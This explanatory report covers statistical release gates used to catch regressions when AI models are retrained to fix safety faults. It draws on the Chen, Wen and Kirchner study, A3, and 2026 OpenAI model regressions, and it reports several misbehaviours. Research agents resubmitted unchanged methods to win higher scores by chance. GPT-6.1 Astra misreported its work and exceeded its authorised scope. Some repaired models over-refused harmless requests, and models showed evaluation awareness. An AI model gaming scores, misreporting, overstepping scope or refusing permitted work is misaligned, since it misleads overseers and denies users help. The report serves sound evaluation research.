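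Tests written for earlier faults show whether those faults have come back, but they miss faults nobody has written a test for, as happened with sycophancy in the GPT-4o update. A release gate can also miss a fault it does test for, because a score from a few hundred prompts varies by chance and the rule for passing has to allow for that variation.

### Ten repairs and three gates

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner that Anthropic released in August 2026, shows how much a release gate can miss. The study had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 repair ten faults in small open-weight models, including deception, sycophancy, social bias and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents worked on one fault at a time. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, received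 its scores and tried again.

Three to five safety benchmarks measured each fault. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method had closed:

(new score − starting score) / (1 − starting score).

A model that went from 0.60 to 0.80 had closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each benchmark, which drops to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The best methods' results ranged from closing 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking.

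Chen and colleagues tested for capability loss using 300 questions from MMLU, 200 problems from GSM8K and 200 prompts from IFEval. They computed a 95% confidence interval for each score and rejected a method if, on any of the three tests, the trained model's interval lay entirely below the starting model's.

All ten winning methods passed. MMLU scores held steady or rose in eight of the ten runs and GSM8K scores in seven, though GSM8K fell by 10.0 points in the reward-hacking run. IFEval scores fell in all ten runs, by between 9.5 and 12.0 points in those for prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy violation and hallucination.

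### Why a 12-point drop passed

For a score p on n prompts, the 95% interval extends about

1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

on either side. With a score of 70% on 200 prompts, this is 6.4 points, so the starting model's interval runs from 63.6% to 76.4%. If the trained model's interval has the same width, it lies entirely below 63.6% only when the score has fallen by about 12.7 points. The exact figure is slightly higher, because the interval widens as the score approaches 50%.

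Chen and colleagues put the threshold at roughly 11 to 13 points and acknowledge that the gate rules out a collapse "rather than certifying that capability is unchanged". In the web edition, they describe the methods as "largely preserving" general capability. Anthropic went further in its public summary, writing that the fixes came "without degrading capabilities", which the IFEval scores don't support.

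Even a model whose true accuracy had fallen by 10 points would fail this gate at most about a quarter of the time. More prompts would help, but detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many prompts. The table assumes scores near 70%.

| Prompts | 95% interval on each score | Drop that separates the two intervals | Drop that a direct comparison detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±6.4 points | 12.7 points | 9.0 points |
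| 800 | ±3.2 points | 6.4 points | 4.5 points |
| 3,200 | ±1.6 points | 3.2 points | 2.2 points |

The last column uses one 95% interval around the difference between the two scores, instead of one around each score. Requiring that two separate intervals not overlap is stricter than necessary, because two independent errors rarely reach their extremes in opposite directions at the same time. With the interval around the difference, most of the five large IFEval drops would probably have counted as significant.

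Because both models answer the same prompts, a developer can measure the difference even more precisely by counting the answers that change, as Harmon and colleagues did. If 30 of the 200 answers go from right to wrong and 10 go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 10 points, with a 95% interval of only about ±6 points.

The ten runs together also give stronger evidence than any one of them. IFEval fell in all ten, which would happen only once in 1,024 times if training had no real effect and each run were an independent coin toss. The runs weren't independent, since they shared five starting models, but even five falls out of five would happen by chance only 3% of the time.

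Under a pass-or-fail rule, a method also gains nothing by staying well clear of the limit. The agents usually tried more than 150 methods per fault, so one that improved safety but lost some instruction following could win as long as it stayed within the limit. In their shared literature survey, one agent recommended a technique to "buy back capability margin". However, 63% of all the methods included some protection for general ability, such as replayed instruction data or a KL penalty towards the starting model.

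The highest-scoring method for deception suggests one way the loss could arise. It trained the model to stick to its own belief when a prompt added pressure, such as the offer of a tip. The agent that designed the method warned that the model might learn to ignore all added text, including legitimate formatting instructions, and included examples meant to prevent this. The IFEval score still fell by at least 9.5 points in the deception run.

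This looks like interference between honesty training and instruction following, but without a control trained on neutral data the evidence establishes only a regression.

### False alarms

A release gate can also be too sensitive. If a model must pass 20 independent tests, and each wrongly flags an unchanged behaviour 5% of the time, a model with no regressions has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of passing them all. It therefore has a 64% chance of triggering at least one false alarm. Real tests overlap, so their false alarms tend to occur together, which makes the chance of at least one somewhat lower.

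The usual correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each has a 0.25% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of any false alarm across them is about 5% again. The correction also makes each test less sensitive. With 200 prompts and scores near 70%, the drop needed to fail one test rises from about 7.5 points to 12.9.

The rule Chen and colleagues used is about equally strict, with a false-alarm rate near 0.3% per test. That would suit a product release with many tests, where each false alarm might waste weeks of work. It suited their search less well, because wrongly rejecting one method out of 150 does little harm when an agent can soon try another.

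A developer can also repeat a failed test on new prompts. A false alarm has only a 5% chance of recurring, whereas a large real drop usually recurs. The second test should be bigger than the first, and the developer should accept its result. Retesting until the model passes makes the gate ineffective, because a model that fails half the time has an 87.5% chance of passing at least one of three attempts.

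The agents in the study sometimes did something similar. Chen and colleagues flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 attempts produced a winning method.

### Losses on tests outside the gate

A repair can pass every check and still make the model worse at something closely related to the original fault. In a side experiment, Chen and colleagues scored the agents on a single prompt-injection benchmark, which tests whether a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but on a related test, where an attacker tries to extract a secret, it left the model worse than before by 11.9% of the gap.

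A model can improve on several benchmarks and still regress. Chen and colleagues also tested models with Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model invents a scenario and plays the user over several turns, and another scores the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. One of the weakest methods for reducing deception had passed the capability gates and improved on every deception benchmark, but under Petri it scored 8.1 for dishonesty, a statistically significant increase from the untrained model's 7.5. The winning method scored 5.7.

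A simpler weakness of jailbreak benchmarks is that a model can do well on them by refusing everything. In further side experiments, the agents worked on one such benchmark at a time, and a check rejected any method that left the model answering too few harmless requests. On HarmBench, the rejected methods had closed 80.1% of the safety gap, compared with 28.6% for the accepted ones. The worst rejected model answered only 6% of harmless requests, while the check required 58%. Without the check, the agents would have chosen over-refusing models as their best work.

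### Repairing ten failures together

Each separate repair was scored on a single fault, so a method could have fixed that fault and caused another without affecting its score. Chen and colleagues therefore also ran joint repairs on two larger models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. For each model, 12 agents worked for a week on ten behaviours at once. These behaviours differed slightly from those in the separate repairs and included deception, sycophancy, self-harm, child safety and emotional reliance.

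Petri scored every submission over 548 adversarial conversations. The agents maximised

(number of behaviours improved / 10) × (geometric mean of the gaps closed on those behaviours).

Closing half the gap on one behaviour and leaving the other nine alone earns 5%, while closing a fifth of the gap on all ten earns 20%. Because this score could still reward a method that damaged one behaviour, Chen and colleagues kept the capability tests and added four gates:

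- **Regression:** no behaviour could become significantly worse.
- **Over-refusal:** the model could not refuse harmless requests significantly more than before.
- **Evaluation awareness:** the model could not show significantly more signs of recognising that it was being tested, since it might then behave well only under test.
- **Coherence:** the model had to keep writing meaningful text, because a judge finds nothing harmful in babble.

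| Outcome | GLM-4-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions scored | 340 | 227 |
| Passed every gate | 267 | 137 |
| Rejected | 73 | 90 |
| Rejected at least partly for over-refusal | 69 | 84 |
| Failed the regression gate | 2 | 0 |
| Best score among those that passed | 21.6% | 38.7% |
| Best score among those rejected | 48.0% | 54.4% |

The ten behaviours were largely compatible. In the GLM run, 116 submissions improved all ten, as did 141 in the Qwen run. But small losses were common. Harmful uplift (practical help with causing harm) got worse in 135 of the GLM submissions, though hardly ever by enough to fail the regression gate.

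The main conflict was between safety and willingness to help. The highest-scoring GLM submission closed 64.5% of the gap on sycophancy and 57.8% on self-harm, compared with 16.7% and 13.3% for the best submission that passed. But it also raised the average over-refusal score, on a scale of 1 to 10, from 1.011 in the untrained model to 1.871. If every extra refusal was a flat rejection of a harmless request, scored at 10, this increase amounts to about 52 of the 548 conversations.

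In the Qwen run, 24 of the rejected submissions had failed GSM8K. The four with the highest scores had lost arithmetic ability and also refused too much.

Chen and colleagues interpret the pattern as a trade-off between helpfulness and overall safety. They add that the best passing score is only the best found in a week of searching, and that a method might exist that gains as much without extra refusals.

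The over-refusal gate was also far more sensitive than the instruction-following gate. The untrained models almost never over-refused, so their scores barely varied and even a tiny rise was significant. One Qwen submission scored 42.8%, more than the winner, and failed only the over-refusal gate. Its average over-refusal score had risen by 0.032, equivalent to about two flat refusals in 548 conversations. In the separate repairs, a model could fail 24 more of 200 IFEval prompts and still pass the instruction-following gate.

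The two over-refusal gates were inconsistent. The winning GLM submission passed although its average rose by 0.036, slightly more than the rise that disqualified the Qwen submission, because the untrained GLM model had a wider interval. A rule based only on statistical significance makes the permitted loss depend on how noisy the test is. A developer who cares about the size of the loss has to decide in advance how much is tolerable, then use enough prompts to detect a loss of that size.

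The winning submissions in both runs were very close to this gate's limit, so both models probably refuse slightly more than they did before training. The gate also scored refusals only in the adversarial conversations. A separate set of harmless prompts, such as XSTest, would better show how the models treat ordinary users.

### An early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8

Chen and colleagues also tried joint repair on a much stronger model. They had Claude Sonnet 5, acting as an agent, repair an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that had been through initial supervised training but not most of Anthropic's later alignment training. The agent could create training data but couldn't change the training method. One repair can worsen another fault. For example, Chen and colleagues cite Africa and Mani's finding that consistency training can reinforce existing misaligned tendencies. They therefore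 had the agent repair all ten failures together and rejected any attempt that significantly worsened one of them. They also rejected attempts that increased over-refusal or made the model more aware of being tested.

In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 solutions. The best one used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. A small dataset can therefore produce much of the improvement that this audit measures, with no significant side effect on the behaviours the gates cover.

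The comparison favours the agent, because it chose its best solution on the same audit that produced the 65%. Anthropic's full training also had to cover many behaviours outside the ten. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains persist after extensive RL on other tasks, which matters for an early checkpoint that would normally receive much more training.

### Side effects of A3's repairs

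An earlier agent, A3, used numerical limits instead of significance tests. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) aimed for a failure rate below 5%, a loss of no more than 1% on capability benchmarks, and as few false alarms on harmless requests as possible. They tested repairs for sycophancy, political bias and jailbreaks that combine several tricks.

A3 starts from one example of bad behaviour and generates related prompts, each with a harmless counterpart. For sycophancy, the user rejects a correct answer in the harmful version and corrects a real mistake in the harmless one. A model that learned never to change its answer would fail the harmless version. A3 then adjusts the mixture of harmful, harmless and general training data over repeated runs.

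The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on existing benchmarks. Lower is better for sycophancy, and higher is better for the other tests.

| Test | Starting model | After the sycophancy repair | After the political repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 68.0% ± 2.3 | 42.0% ± 2.5 | – |
| Political neutrality | 45.7% ± 2.5 | – | 70.4% ± 2.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 52.9% ± 2.5 | 52.4% ± 2.5 | 52.4% ± 2.5 |
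| GPQA | 31.5% ± 2.3 | 33.5% ± 2.3 | 31.2% ± 2.3 |

Both repairs worked, and the measured capability losses are within the 1% limit, but the test was too small to confirm that the true losses are. The margins of error match one standard error on about 400 questions, so the 95% interval on the half-point fall in MMLU-Pro is roughly ±7 points if the errors are independent. Measuring such a loss to within one point would take about 19,000 questions per model, or fewer if the models' answers were compared question by question.

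These results don't show whether A3 has fewer side effects than the methods in Chen and colleagues' study. Zhang and colleagues did not report IFEval, the test on which all ten of the later repairs scored lower. The table also has no result for political neutrality after the sycophancy repair, so we can't tell whether the repair changed it. However, A3's matched harmless prompts test for over-refusal more directly than audit conversations do. After the sycophancy repair, the model failed on 5.3% of unfamiliar harmful prompts, just above the target, and was needlessly defensive on 1.1% of harmless ones.

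Llama-3.1-8B was harder to repair than Qwen. When Zhang and colleagues trained it with the settings that had worked for Qwen, its MMLU-Pro score fell from 46% to 12%, a regression that even a simple pre-release test would catch. To avoid this, A3 used 85% of the training budget for general data, and the failure rate for sycophancy then fell by little more than 2%. Zhang and colleagues recommend mixing safety data into the main post-training run instead of training a finished model on it.

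### Regressions that developers reported in 2026

The clearest case of a developer acting on a regression in 2026 is OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company confirmed the cancellation on 28 September. *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model had improved on "model laziness" but fell short on staying within the scope its users had authorised and on how it reported its work to them.

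Internal tests also found more deception in the model than in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, including cases in which the model misreported what it had done. This comparison suggests a regression, whereas falling short of a standard isn't necessarily one, since GPT-6 Astra might have fallen short too. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain said the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the report doesn't identify.

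Training for persistence is a plausible cause. A model that learns to keep going when a task gets difficult may also keep going when it should stop and ask for permission. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes OpenAI as having to choose between a more persistent model and one that avoids unauthorised actions. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Jain also spoke of a trade-off.

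The public evidence doesn't show that persistence training was the cause. The reports contain no scores and no comparison with a version trained without it. Other changes to the data, the rewards or the length of training could have produced the same result. Even if persistence training was responsible, one failed version can't show that every model that could be trained faces the same trade-off.

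OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra gives some reason to doubt that it does. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports OpenAI's claims that the model scored 15 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Terra on a benchmark of professional tasks and was more likely to stay within scope and disclose its limitations. Terra was compared with a different, older predecessor than Astra was, so this is only weak evidence about what was possible for Astra.

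A regression doesn't always stop a release. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, quotes the system card (a developer's published report on a model's tests) for those two models. Both performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. A similar fault was one of those that had counted against GPT-6.1 Astra, yet OpenAI released these models. Without comparable scores, outsiders can't tell whether the fault was milder or the standard had changed.

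OpenAI also found that the two models resisted jailbreaks less well than before, and adjusted the threshold at which the models refuse high-risk requests. Mowshowitz thinks this partly solved the problem. It could also cause more over-refusal, so after any such repair the model should have to pass a test on harmless requests before release. The quoted findings do not include a cause for either regression.

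GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, which makes a regression gate's comparison of the two models less reliable. If the newer model recognises tests more often and behaves better when it does, it could match the older model's scores and still behave worse in ordinary use. Mowshowitz goes further and takes similar scores as a sign that alignment is getting worse. That conclusion needs evidence that awareness changed the models' answers. A developer could look for this evidence by comparing test results with monitored conversations from real use.
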